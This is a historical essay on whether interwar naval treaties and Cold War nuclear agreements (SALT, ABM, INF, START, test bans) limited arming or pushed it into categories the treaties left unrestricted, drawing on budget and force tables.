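Bull also overstated how quickly the United States joined in. Congress authorised eight large cruisers only in December 1924 and voted no money for them at the time. In February 1927 the British Empire had eleven cruisers under construction, Japan had six, and the United States had two (Hansard, 1927).

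Submarine construction was just as uneven. France completed 6 submarines in 1921–25 and 25 in 1926–30, and in 1931 it was still building 43 ordered before 1930. Between the same periods, Japanese completions fell from 35 to 24 and American completions from 44 to 4.

Walsh, who wanted a larger American navy, told the Senate in 1930 that the other four powers had built or authorised 400 naval vessels since 1922, against 11 for the United States. His count treats a submarine and a large cruiser as equal and leaves out the ships America already had. At the end of 1929 it had 307,155 tons of destroyers, more than Britain and Japan combined, and many of them had been built during the war. Even so, American inaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that a treaty automatically pushes money into whatever it leaves unrestricted.

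### Battlecruisers that became aircraft carriers

The 1922 treaty limited aircraft carriers, but only loosely. Hughes had proposed 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and the conference raised this to 135,000. None of the three largest navies had reached its ceiling by the end of 1929. A table in Hansard gives Britain 115,350 tons of carriers at that date, the United States 76,286 and Japan 61,270.

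To save money, the 1922 treaty allowed each country to convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into aircraft carriers. The converted carriers could displace 33,000 tons, 6,000 more than the limit for other carriers. The United States converted the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted the battlecruiser Akagi and the battleship Kaga. Both Japanese ships appear on the list of ships for scrapping reproduced by ibiblio, and both launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

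Critics who say that the treaty sped up carrier development are probably right, although it did not create the demand. Japan's 1920 programme already included two carriers, and Hughes set aside tonnage for carriers in his first proposal. The treaty stopped most battleship construction and made large, partly built hulls available for conversion. But navies did not rush to build more carriers. Walsh recalled that in 1932 the United States still had only two.

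### From Geneva to London

In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy, which relied heavily on submarines, stayed away. The Americans had few bases in the Pacific and wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns. The British had trade routes to protect worldwide and preferred smaller guns. Britain was also reluctant to grant the United States an equal number of cruisers, since America had no comparable empire to defend. The British and Japanese worked out a compromise at the American delegates' suggestion, but the Americans rejected it.

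After the conference failed, Congress passed the largest naval construction bill in a decade. Bull wrote that the Anglo-American cruiser race of 1927–29 caused serious friction. Neither navy seriously expected to fight the other, but competition in this unlimited category of ship damaged relations between two fairly friendly countries.

The London Treaty of 1930 closed the gap for three of the five navies. President Hoover overruled his naval advisers and accepted fewer 8-inch cruisers and more with 6-inch guns. Hansard (1930) gives the effect on each country's plans:

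- Britain cancelled three planned 8-inch cruisers, leaving the Commonwealth with fifteen.
- The United States had planned twenty-three and agreed to complete no more than fifteen before 1936, with an option on three more after that.
- Japan stayed at twelve and gave up further ships that it had expected to build.

These reductions are better evidence of constraint than a comparison of budgets, because the governments had made the plans before they signed. But some of the planned ships may have been bargaining chips, and the treaty still let the American fleet grow. It allowed the United States to build 6-inch cruisers that it had long postponed. Within months of the conference, according to Hansard (1930), Congress had voted about $49 million for new warships, including five more 8-inch cruisers.

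The limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines did not bind France or Italy, and an attempt to include them failed in 1931. The treaty set off a political crisis in Japan because the government had accepted roughly seven-tenths of American strength in the smaller ships, against the wishes of many naval officers. An assassin shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, and the last liberal cabinet in Japan before 1945 fell soon afterwards.

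### Japan leaves

In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the naval treaties (Arms Control Wonk blog, 2012). A second London conference did not persuade Japan to stay. A weaker treaty of 1936 kept the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship. It also reduced the largest permitted gun to 14 inches, but only if the other Washington powers accepted the smaller gun. The limits on fleet totals expired on 31 December 1936.

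Walsh wrote that the naval race then "started in full speed throughout the world". In 1938 Congress authorised a fleet about 23% larger than the treaties had allowed. The historian Stephen Pelz, whom the U.S. Naval Institute cites, saw the failure of the second London conference as the start of a race that led to Pearl Harbor.

The naval building after 1936 suggests that the treaties had held some navies back. But much else had changed since 1930, including Japan's seizure of Manchuria and the rise of fascist governments in Europe, so navies might have expanded even if the limits had never existed. The treaty totals for smaller ships had hardly restrained the United States, which was below them, and Congress did not authorise enough ships to reach them until 1934. The ban on new battleships had restrained the country more.

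### What the budgets show

The Admiralty's figures also cover total naval spending, in millions of each country's own currency:

| Year | Britain (£) | United States ($) | Japan (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | 76.0 | 500.2 | 483.6 |
| 1922–23 | 57.5 | 346.1 | 373.9 |
| 1925–26 | 60.0 | 317.5 | 229.0 |
| 1928–29 | 57.1 | 366.4 | 268.1 |
| 1930–31 (estimates) | 52.4 | 401.0 | 262.9 |

All three budgets fell sharply in the year after the treaty and stayed below their 1921–22 levels for the rest of the decade. French naval estimates, by contrast, rose from 743 million francs in 1922–23 to 3,140 million in 1930–31, although the franc lost much of its value in those years. Italian estimates doubled.

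Suppose Japan would have gone on spending 484 million yen a year on its navy without the treaty. By 1925–26 it was spending 229 million, or 255 million less. Even if the whole 484 million would have gone on capital ships and the whole 229 million went on other things, the displacement share would be only 47% (229/484), meaning that 47% of the money removed from capital ships moved elsewhere. The real share would have been lower, because Japan was already paying for other ships and for sailors in 1921.

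But if Japan would have cut its budget to 229 million yen anyway, the treaty would not have changed the total. All the money it removed from capital ships would have gone to something else, making the displacement share 100%.

Some evidence supports this second assumption. Japan had to rebuild Tokyo and Yokohama after the 1923 earthquake, and its finance minister cut the navy's 1925 estimates by fifty million yen. Taxpayers elsewhere were also tired of paying for warships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes the British newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe, who asked in 1921 why nations should waste money on "probably useless battleships". British estimates for new ships were under £6 million in both 1920 and 1921, compared with £18.7 million in 1914. Hughes doubted that Congress would pay for a large building programme.

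After the treaty, British spending on new ships rose from £3.2 million in 1922 to £10.0 million in 1927. This included the two battleships that the treaty allowed, and the published totals do not separate them from the cruisers. Without that breakdown, and without knowing what each government would have spent without the treaty, the data do not support an estimate of the share of spending that moved to other types of ship in any of the five navies.

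Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaties restrained some arming for over a decade, since the powers spent less on large warships even as other arming continued. Costlow writes that arms control agreements typically do not end competition but "merely shift" it into uncontrolled areas. Both conclusions are consistent with more cruisers and fewer battleships, but they differ on whether total arming fell. The evidence favours Coe and Vaynman on this point for Britain, the United States and Japan. Postwar economies explain part of the fall in spending, but the United States had already paid for much of the work on ships that it then scrapped, and Japan's legislature had approved a large shipbuilding programme. The two countries probably would not both have abandoned so many ships without an agreement.

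Naval officers at the time also thought the treaty constrained them. Gray cites a later American government study which found that naval professionals in the signatory nations unanimously condemned it. That overstates the opposition, since at least one of Hughes's naval advisers, William Pratt, defended the treaty on political grounds. But widespread opposition would be surprising if the treaty had only banned ships that nobody wanted.

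The case that the treaties constrained France and Italy is much weaker. Neither had a large battleship programme to give up in 1921, and both later expanded their fleets of smaller ships. The treaties may not have shifted spending to those ships either, because they cut little battleship spending and so freed little money for submarines.

### Why armies and air forces stayed free

The powers never agreed to limit their armies or air forces. Hughes's 1921 plan left out even naval aircraft, on the ground that a country could readily adapt some commercial aircraft for naval use.

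Coe and Vaynman show that civil aviation added to the problem posed by factories that could switch to bombers. A government might use it to maintain a disguised air force in peacetime, or convert airliners in wartime. British officials wrote of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation" and thought that limits would be easier if the two had developed differently. Aerial photographs could help an intelligence service count the aircraft on a rival's airfields, but they revealed little about the rival's reserves or how many more aircraft its factories could build in a war.

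Merchant ships raised a similar problem on a smaller scale, because an armed liner could do some of a cruiser's work but could not replace a battleship. The 1922 treaty let countries strengthen the decks of merchant ships to carry guns of up to 6 inches, but banned other peacetime preparations for turning them into warships.

Conscription let armies expand quickly, and it could help an air force too. The British complained that in an emergency France could draft skilled mechanics from every trade into its air force without paying to train them in peacetime.

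Coe and Vaynman suggest that banning all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military, would have avoided the inspections that Britain and the United States feared. Spies would not have had to tell the two apart, and armies would have expanded more slowly. But every country would have had to give up civilian vehicles, which may have been worth more to them than the limits.

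## Did SALT and the ABM Treaty slow the nuclear arms race or change its direction?

Like the naval treaties, the first agreements to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces capped the number of large objects that took years to build. On 26 May 1972, after more than two years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against such missiles and had no end date.

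The Soviet Union had expanded its missile force rapidly in the late 1960s, and the Vietnam War had made Congress reluctant to pay for new American weapons. Cameron (2020) writes in *What History Can Teach* that Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the SALT freeze, but that it was the best deal he could get.

### What the freeze left out

The *Interim Agreement* (1972, Federation of American Scientists copy) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build underground silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. This left the Soviet Union with 1,618 ICBM launchers and the United States with 1,054. The Soviet Union could increase its submarine launchers (missile tubes) from 740 to 950, and the United States from 656 to 710, but only by retiring an older silo or tube for each new one.

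Both countries could still put better missiles in their existing launchers. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile carried, how accurate they were, or how many bombers each side had. It also left out mobile ICBMs, because the United States withdrew its proposed ban in order to conclude the deal.

The negotiators chose to limit launchers largely because each side could count them by satellite. The failed freeze of 1964 would have covered the missiles themselves, which American satellites still could not reliably observe in 1972, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its forces from them. Warheads were even harder to count because they sit inside the missile's nose. American officials had warned in 1964 that inspecting the nose could reveal secrets about US warheads and the devices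 that helped them get past defences.

Besides verification, the American lead in MIRVs was probably a reason for leaving warheads out. The Nixon administration used the country's lead in warheads to defend an agreement that allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. In 1979 the two countries agreed to limit the warheads on each type of missile, relying on what they could observe of each other's flight tests rather than on inspectors. They might have managed something similar in 1972, but the United States would have had to give up much of its advantage.

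### More warheads on the same launchers

A MIRV carries its warheads on a small platform with its own engines and guidance computer. After the main rocket drops away, the platform steers towards the first target and releases a warhead, then changes course for the next target and releases another. According to the Naval Submarine League, the United States began deploying the Minuteman III, an ICBM with three warheads, in 1970, and the Poseidon, a submarine missile that could carry ten, in 1971.

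Putting a MIRV in an existing silo adds warheads without adding a launcher. The two governments declared their forces when they signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979, in figures reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers, and 550 of them held MIRVs. With three warheads on each of those missiles and one on each of the other 504, the total is:

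550 × 3 + 504 = 2,154 warheads

It also had 656 submarine launchers, and 496 of them held MIRVs. If each of those missiles carried ten warheads and the others carried one, the total is:

496 × 10 + 160 = 5,120 warheads

Together, 1,710 launchers could carry about 7,270 warheads, more than four times as many as with one warhead each.

The table below combines the 1972 limits and the 1979 declarations with two sets of warhead estimates. The 1979 and 1981 estimates are the Pentagon's, as given in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997). The 1990 estimates come from *Making A Virtue of Necessity* (Norris and Cochran, 1990).

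| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers, 1972 | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Missile launchers, 1979 | 1,710 | 2,348 |
| Missile launchers and bombers, 1979 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Missile launchers and bombers, 1990 | 1,847 | 2,448 |
| Strategic warheads, January 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 |
| Strategic warheads, January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Strategic warheads, 1990 | 12,000 | 11,300 |

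The Soviet Union began deploying its main MIRVed ICBMs only in 1975, so counting one warhead per missile gives it roughly 2,400 missile warheads in 1972. Its 1985 total lay between the 1981 and 1990 figures. The yearly series in Historical Statistics of the United States gives 2,936 U.S. missile warheads in 1970, 7,896 in 1979 and 7,861 in 1985.

Including bomber weapons, the same series gives totals of 9,401, 14,148 and 14,040 for those three years. The 1979 total is far above the Pentagon's 9,200, mostly because it counts more bomber weapons. Norris and Cochran explain that the Pentagon understated these weapons in its public figures because the true number would have revealed too much about its war plans. Missile warheads are therefore a safer guide to the trend.

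### Did SALT cause the growth?

SALT I permitted the growth in American missile warheads during the 1970s but did not start it. The two American MIRV missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon, were entering service before Nixon went to Moscow. The number of American missile warheads had reached 5,002 by 1972, and the growth since 1970 made up about 42% of the increase between 1970 and 1979. Most of the rest came from completing the same two programmes. Minuteman III deployment ended in 1975 and Poseidon deployment in 1978, and the number of missile warheads did not exceed its 1978 level until 1986.

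The Soviet case is less clear, because the main deployments followed the agreement. Between November 1978 and June 1979, the Soviet Union increased its MIRVed launchers from 704 to 752 while its total missile launchers stayed at 2,348. It could add warheads this way without breaking the freeze. But it also had a reason to deploy MIRVs regardless of the freeze, since the United States already had them.

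The freeze may still have limited the number of Soviet launchers. In November 1978, a year after the Interim Agreement's five-year term had ended, the Soviet Union was still observing the agreement's limit of 950 submarine launchers. It had exactly 950, and it had cut its ICBM launchers from 1,618 to 1,398. The United States still had 656 submarine launchers, 54 fewer than its maximum, so its ceiling had not constrained it.

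Norris and Cochran are more sceptical. They write that the SALT negotiators set launcher limits "largely to accommodate future programs". If Moscow had planned to build 950 submarine launchers anyway, reaching that number would not show restraint. But they also note that the Soviet Union withdrew some SS-17s, MIRVed missiles it had begun deploying only in 1975, to stay within the SALT ceilings. Withdrawing fairly new missiles is better evidence of constraint than retiring old ones.

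To show that the freeze channelled Soviet effort into MIRVs, we would need to know how many extra warheads Moscow deployed because it could not build more silos. Suppose the freeze prevented 500 new single-warhead missiles, and Soviet planners responded by adding 250 warheads to other missiles. The displacement share, measured in warheads, would be 50%. It would still be 50% if the Soviet Union had also added thousands of warheads for other reasons, but the published totals do not separate those from the 250.

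### The assurances of 1972

American military leaders asked for three assurances in return for supporting the 1972 agreements, two of which Gray quotes from the congressional hearings. One was "Aggressive Improvements and Modernization Programs", which meant making American forces as capable as possible within the limits and planning to expand rapidly beyond them if the agreements collapsed. The other was "Vigorous Research and Development Programs" to keep American weapons technologically superior.

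These assurances are direct evidence of channelling, because the officials responsible for carrying out the limits wanted more effort in areas the limits didn't cover. The assurances worried Senator William Fulbright, and Gray found his concern understandable. In 1974 Gray wrote that the available evidence suggested SALT I had encouraged the technological arms race, although he acknowledged that data on its consequences were still missing.

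The Nixon administration acted on the same idea when it pressed ahead with studies for a new ICBM, the MX, as well as the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Cameron writes that it did so partly to win conservative support for the agreements and partly to secure the approval of the Defense Department, whose secretary, Melvin Laird, insisted on such improvements. SALT left these programmes unrestricted and, if Congress would otherwise have cut them, also helped secure their funding.

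But Cameron also gives a reason to think much of this work would have continued without SALT. Since the early 1960s, American governments had relied on a nuclear advantage to convince their European allies that the United States would defend them. Nixon told his National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter". By about 1970 the Soviet Union had almost as many launchers as the United States, so better technology became the main way to preserve that advantage.

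The assurances therefore show what military leaders wanted from SALT, but not how much they would have received without it. They also did not lead to a quick rise in warheads beyond the existing MIRV programmes. The Trident missile entered service in 1979, but the total number of American missile warheads did not rise for several years afterwards. The new effort went largely into better missiles and, later, bomber weapons.

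### Accuracy and cruise missiles

A more accurate warhead is more likely to destroy a missile in its silo. According to Maurer, Laird told Nixon that under SALT I the United States could make the Minuteman more accurate "at a very small price" and stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Satellites could see a silo but not the accuracy of the missile inside it, and a limit on launchers did not prevent either country from improving accuracy.

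Accuracy matters more when missiles carry MIRVs. Suppose an attacker needs two accurate warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, it uses two missiles for each enemy missile it destroys, so attacking weakens it relative to its rival. With ten warheads per missile, one missile can destroy five. The side that fires first then gains, even if both sides started with the same number of launchers.

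Schelling had approved of the 1972 agreements, but in the winter of 1985 he complained that arms control had since "gone off the tracks". According to Cameron's summary, Schelling argued that negotiators had debated the number of weapons while neglecting accuracy, speed and the number of warheads per target.

Cruise missiles were another way around the launcher limits. They are small pilotless aircraft that fly to their target and explode, and a bomber can carry many of them. SALT I did not mention them. During the SALT II talks, Ford administration officials drafted changes that would have left cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range unlimited "for time being". The Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* shows that they also wanted to delete a Soviet-proposed ban on sea-launched cruise missiles.

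In June 1979 the United States had only three heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Between 1982 and 1987 it deployed about 1,600 of these missiles on its B-52s. They account for much of the growth in American strategic weapons during the 1980s. This fits the view that SALT I channelled the arms race into bombers, which it did not limit. But cruise missiles also had military advantages, and the United States would surely have deployed some without any agreement.

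### SALT II tries to close the gap

By November 1974 the two governments had agreed on the outline of a new treaty, and President Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It covered much more than the first agreement. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the SALT II treaty (1979), the main limits for each side are:

- 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981
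- 1,320 launchers for MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles
- 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles alone
- 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs

The treaty also capped the warheads on each missile. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more warheads than the most it had carried in flight tests. A new ICBM could carry at most ten, and a submarine-launched missile at most fourteen. The United States separately promised to keep no more than three warheads on each Minuteman III, although it had tested the missile with seven.

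To make these limits verifiable, the negotiators agreed that if a country had tested a type of launcher with a MIRV, every launcher of that type would count as MIRVed, whatever it carried. During later tests, each manoeuvre that the platform made to aim a warhead would count as a release, even if it released nothing. Otherwise a country could have practised aiming twelve warheads while releasing only ten.

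These caps were real but loose. A country that filled every permitted place for MIRVed missiles with the largest permitted number of warheads could in principle have had:

820 × 10 + 380 × 14 = 13,520 warheads

Neither country could have reached that figure with the missiles it had in 1979, because most of them had lower individual limits. Still, the Soviet Union had 608 MIRVed ICBM launchers and could add 212 more. The treaty required larger cuts in the combined total of launchers and bombers. To get down to 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States 33.

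SALT II also gave both countries a reason to build bombers with cruise missiles. A country with 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles could add 120 such bombers, but no more launchers, before reaching the combined limit of 1,320. The treaty allowed up to 20 cruise missiles on each bomber of an existing type, so those 120 bombers could carry 2,400.

The US Senate never approved SALT II. Maurer attributes this to conservative criticism that it did not reduce the size of Soviet missiles, which were large enough to carry more warheads than American ones. President Reagan abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986, partly because the Soviets encrypted the data their missiles sent back during tests, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The encryption mattered more than it would have in 1972, because verifying limits on warheads depended on observing tests.

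### What the ABM Treaty stopped

The ABM Treaty is better evidence of constraint, because it capped an entire system of defence at a very low level. It allowed each country two sites, one protecting its capital and one protecting a field of ICBMs, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each (treaty text, Federation of American Scientists). In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site each.

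The treaty also blocked several ways around those limits. Neither country could develop or test missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Each also agreed not to give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, and to build new early-warning radars only on its borders, facing outwards. These provisions left much less room for substitutes than SALT I did.

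Before the treaty, the Nixon administration had planned a much larger missile defence. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system of twelve sites across the United States. The Defense Department later suggested placing several short-range interceptors beside each ICBM silo, which would have required thousands of interceptors and hundreds of radars, but it never built them. The United States finished one Safeguard site, near Grand Forks in North Dakota, and closed it in 1975 because it cost too much, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow.

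Congress might have stopped most of the American system even without the treaty. In August 1969, the Senate approved money for the first phase of Safeguard only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how Laird and his deputy, David Packard, soon concluded that Congress would not pay for all twelve sites. By 1971 they hoped for four. Without the treaty, the United States would therefore most likely have built only a few sites, so the treaty prevented less than the twelve-site plan suggests.

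The closure of Grand Forks is further evidence for this, though not conclusive. If one site was not worth its running costs, Congress might not have paid for several. But a single site with 100 interceptors was too small to protect the country, and a larger system might have attracted more support. We have even less evidence about the Soviet Union. It built no second site, but we don't know how many it would have built without the treaty.

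Supporters of the treaty also argued that it would restrain offensive weapons. Its preamble calls limits on defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". A country that expects its rival to shoot down some of its warheads has a reason to build more. If each interceptor destroys one warhead, an attacker needs 100 extra warheads to exhaust a site with 100 interceptors. An American missile submarine had sixteen launchers, so with ten warheads on each missile it carried 160. Twelve sites of the same size would absorb 1,200 warheads, or the load of about eight submarines.

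This logic had influenced American planning. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) describes the American MIRVs as a threat to the Soviet Union's few defences. If the MIRV programme had been mainly meant to overcome those defences, it should have slowed once the treaty capped the defences. But the number of American missile warheads rose by almost 3,000 between 1972 and 1978. The Soviet Union began deploying its MIRVed ICBMs in 1975, the year the United States closed its only missile defence site.

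The treaty therefore did not remove the main reasons for building more warheads, though it may have removed another. If both sides had built large defences, each government could have argued for even more warheads, and the totals of the 1980s might have been higher. No country outside the treaty resembled the superpowers closely enough for a comparison.

### Did the treaty only buy time?

Maurer argues that some American officials wanted the ABM Treaty to gain time. This argument rests partly on the state of the two countries' missile defence programmes in the late 1960s. The Soviet Union was progressing rapidly, while Congress would not fund an American system to match. An equal limit would hold the Soviet Union to roughly what Congress was willing to buy. Laird and Packard believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system.

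The treaty's terms support this account of their motives. Some American officials wanted to ban missile defences completely, which would have been easier to verify. The Defense Department preferred to keep a small system and test ranges, even though this made Soviet cheating harder to detect. The department and Nixon's national security staff also insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw if it decided its supreme interests were at stake. The treaty did not restrict research that stopped short of testing, and in June 1972 Laird told senators that the United States would "vigorously pursue a comprehensive ABM technology program".

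The negotiations complicate the claim about a Soviet lead in missile defence. Cameron writes that missile defence was the area of greatest Soviet concern, and that Moscow pressed for limits because it feared advanced American systems. A country that expected to stay ahead would have had less reason to seek limits. Both accounts can be right if the Soviet Union was ahead in building defences but expected the United States to overtake it. In that case, Washington accepted the treaty because it feared Soviet defences in the near term, while Moscow feared the defences the United States would build later.

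The ABM Treaty also lasted much longer than a short delay would have. In 1972 the United States declared that it might leave it if the two sides did not agree to more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years. They had not done so by the autumn of 1977, but in their review of the treaty that year they concluded that it still served both countries' interests. In the 1980s Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on advanced missile defences, challenged the treaty's limits on testing. When he left office, the technology was not ready and the treaty was still in force.

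Maurer's evidence explains why the Pentagon accepted the limits, but a treaty that officials support for competitive reasons can still constrain their own country. Neither side fielded a nationwide missile defence for almost three decades. We don't know how much of this was due to the treaty, particularly in the years when the American technology was too immature to deploy. Money that would have gone to interceptors may have gone to research instead, but we cannot calculate what share did without spending figures for both.

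The ABM Treaty's limits probably constrained the United States most in the late 1990s. By then many American officials thought missile defence technology was ready for serious testing and deployment, and smaller missile arsenals in other countries had given them a new reason to want it. The Clinton administration asked Russia to change the treaty so that the United States could deploy more defences, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw.

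## What happened when treaties banned weapons or cut arsenals?

SALT let both superpowers keep nearly all the weapons they already had. Later, the INF Treaty eliminated a class of missile and START I reduced their overall arsenals. Other treaties restricted nuclear tests or outlawed biological and chemical weapons.

### A class of missile disappears

The INF Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy every land-based missile in the banned range, including those with conventional warheads. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a summary of the treaty's terms, puts the total at 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Harahan (2019) reports in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991.

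Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington, but it also removed the threat of the American Pershing II, whose very short flight time meant it could strike at the Soviet leadership with little warning. Coe and Vaynman note that both governments thought missiles of this range made war more likely. The treaty also stopped NATO from finishing its planned deployment of 572 American missiles in Europe, which is better evidence of constraint than the destruction of old stock.

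The treaty depended on a compromise over inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere" at any site connected with missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. When a treaty began to look likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth technology and advanced radar. Officials called this the "Fruit Loops" problem, because Soviet inspectors could have asked to visit a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections. By 1987 the two sides had nearly swapped positions. A Soviet negotiator complained that the Americans would send inspectors only to a factory's gates, while Moscow was offering to let them inside. Coe and Vaynman think that some of the Soviet offers were bluffs.

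The final treaty provided five kinds of inspection:

- baseline inspections, to check each side's declared missiles and sites
- elimination inspections, to watch the missiles being destroyed
- closeout inspections, to confirm that a base or factory had stopped its banned activity
- short-notice inspections of declared sites
- permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory in each country

The monitored Soviet factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked like the banned SS-20. American inspectors installed an X-ray scanner at the factory's exit that could measure a missile's second stage, where the two types differed, without opening the container. The scanner caused disputes, and the Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. Both governments accepted that some cheating might escape notice, because full access would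 have exposed too many other secrets. The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), but the ban continued until 2019.

The United States already had a substitute for its banned ground-launched cruise missile, which was a version of the Tomahawk. Sea-launched missiles stayed legal, so the Navy kept its Tomahawks, and American forces fired almost 300 of them with conventional warheads at Iraq in 1991. The treaty also let each side remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles, and the United States reused warheads from the Pershing II in a new type of bomb.

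But nuclear weapons did not simply move from land to sea. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered nuclear Tomahawks off American ships, and Gorbachev soon announced similar steps, though no treaty required either of them to act. If the Cold War had continued, the treaty's lack of limits at sea might have mattered much more. The Navy's conventional Tomahawks predated the treaty, so their use in Iraq is weak evidence about whether the treaty pushed weapons to sea.

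### START I and the Soviet collapse

START I, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, allowed each side 1,600 long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads. The two governments assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could open the nose of a randomly chosen missile to check that it carried no more. This closed much of the gap that SALT I had left, because a country could no longer add warheads freely to a fixed number of launchers. The two sides met the limits by the deadline of December 2001:

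| | Limit | United States, 1990 | United States, 2001 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Russia, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 1,238 | 2,500 | 1,136 |
| Warheads under treaty rules | 6,000 | 10,563 | 5,949 | 10,271 | 5,518 |

Both countries cut their counted warheads by about 45%, but the rules undercounted bombers' weapons. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry sixteen bombs. The treaty also did not require the two countries to dismantle warheads removed from missiles, and the United States stored many so that it could put them back. The treaty therefore cut the forces ready for use more than it cut the supply of warheads.

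The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, which makes the Russian figures hard to interpret. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited long-range missiles, and all three gave them up by the end of 1996. Russia could afford only a few new missiles a year, and by 2001 it was almost 500 warheads below its limit, so it would probably have made deep cuts even without a treaty. START I still affected how the cuts were made, because it gave the new states common rules for removing their weapons and let American inspectors watch.

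The United States is a better test, because it could have paid for a larger force. It finished only 51 warheads below its limit, which suggests that the limit mattered. But it had also lost its main rival, and Bush had taken 450 older missiles off alert in 1991, three years before START I took effect. In the late 1990s, the limit helped keep the American arsenal large, because Congress barred the president from reducing the main forces below their START I levels until a second treaty, START II, entered into force, which it never did.

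### Nuclear tests go underground

The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Seismic stations could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union accepted some visits in principle but regarded compulsory ones as espionage. The governments could not agree on a number of visits, and as Coe and Vaynman explain, they banned only the tests they could check from outside.

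*Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a compilation of official and scientific records, allows a comparison of the three original signatories before and after the treaty. *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* gives these totals for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain:

| Year | Atmosphere or under water | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 116 |
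| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 | 69 |
| 1962 | 117 | 60 | 177 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 47 |
| 1964 | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| 1965 | 0 | 53 | 53 |
| 1966 | 0 | 66 | 66 |
| 1967 | 0 | 59 | 59 |
| 1968 | 0 | 73 | 73 |

The three countries had informally paused testing from November 1958 until September 1961, which explains the zeros and perhaps some of the rush that followed.

How much testing moved underground depends on what one assumes would have happened without the treaty. If the average for 1958–62 had continued, the three countries would have carried out about 55 tests a year in the atmosphere or under water and 17 underground. From 1964 to 1968 they averaged none and 61. The displacement share, counted in tests, is then:

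(61.4 − 17.2) ÷ (55.2 − 0) = 44.2 ÷ 55.2 = 80%

If 1962 is the baseline, the share is about 1%, because the number of underground tests had already reached 60 that year. If the baseline is 1953–57, before the rush and the pause, the share is 215%, which would mean the treaty increased the total. None of these baselines is very good. The United States had moved much of its testing underground by 1962, so the treaty probably sped up a change that had already begun.

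The ban didn't stop weapons development. The United States carried out 683 underground tests from 1964 until it stopped testing in 1992, about two-thirds of all its tests. Moving tests underground greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although some explosions leaked. It also made very large tests impractical, but weapons designers lost little that they needed. The Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons in the atmosphere in 1961, while the largest American underground test, in 1971, was about 5 megatons.

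France and China did not sign the treaty and carried out 69 atmospheric tests after 1963. But France moved its tests underground in 1975, and China stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1980. By 1975, protests against French tests in the Pacific had grown, and Australia and New Zealand had taken France to the International Court of Justice. So the treaty alone does not explain why atmospheric tests ended, even if it helped make them unacceptable.

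### Simulation replaces explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. It has 188 signatures but is not in force because it still needs ratification by nine specific countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

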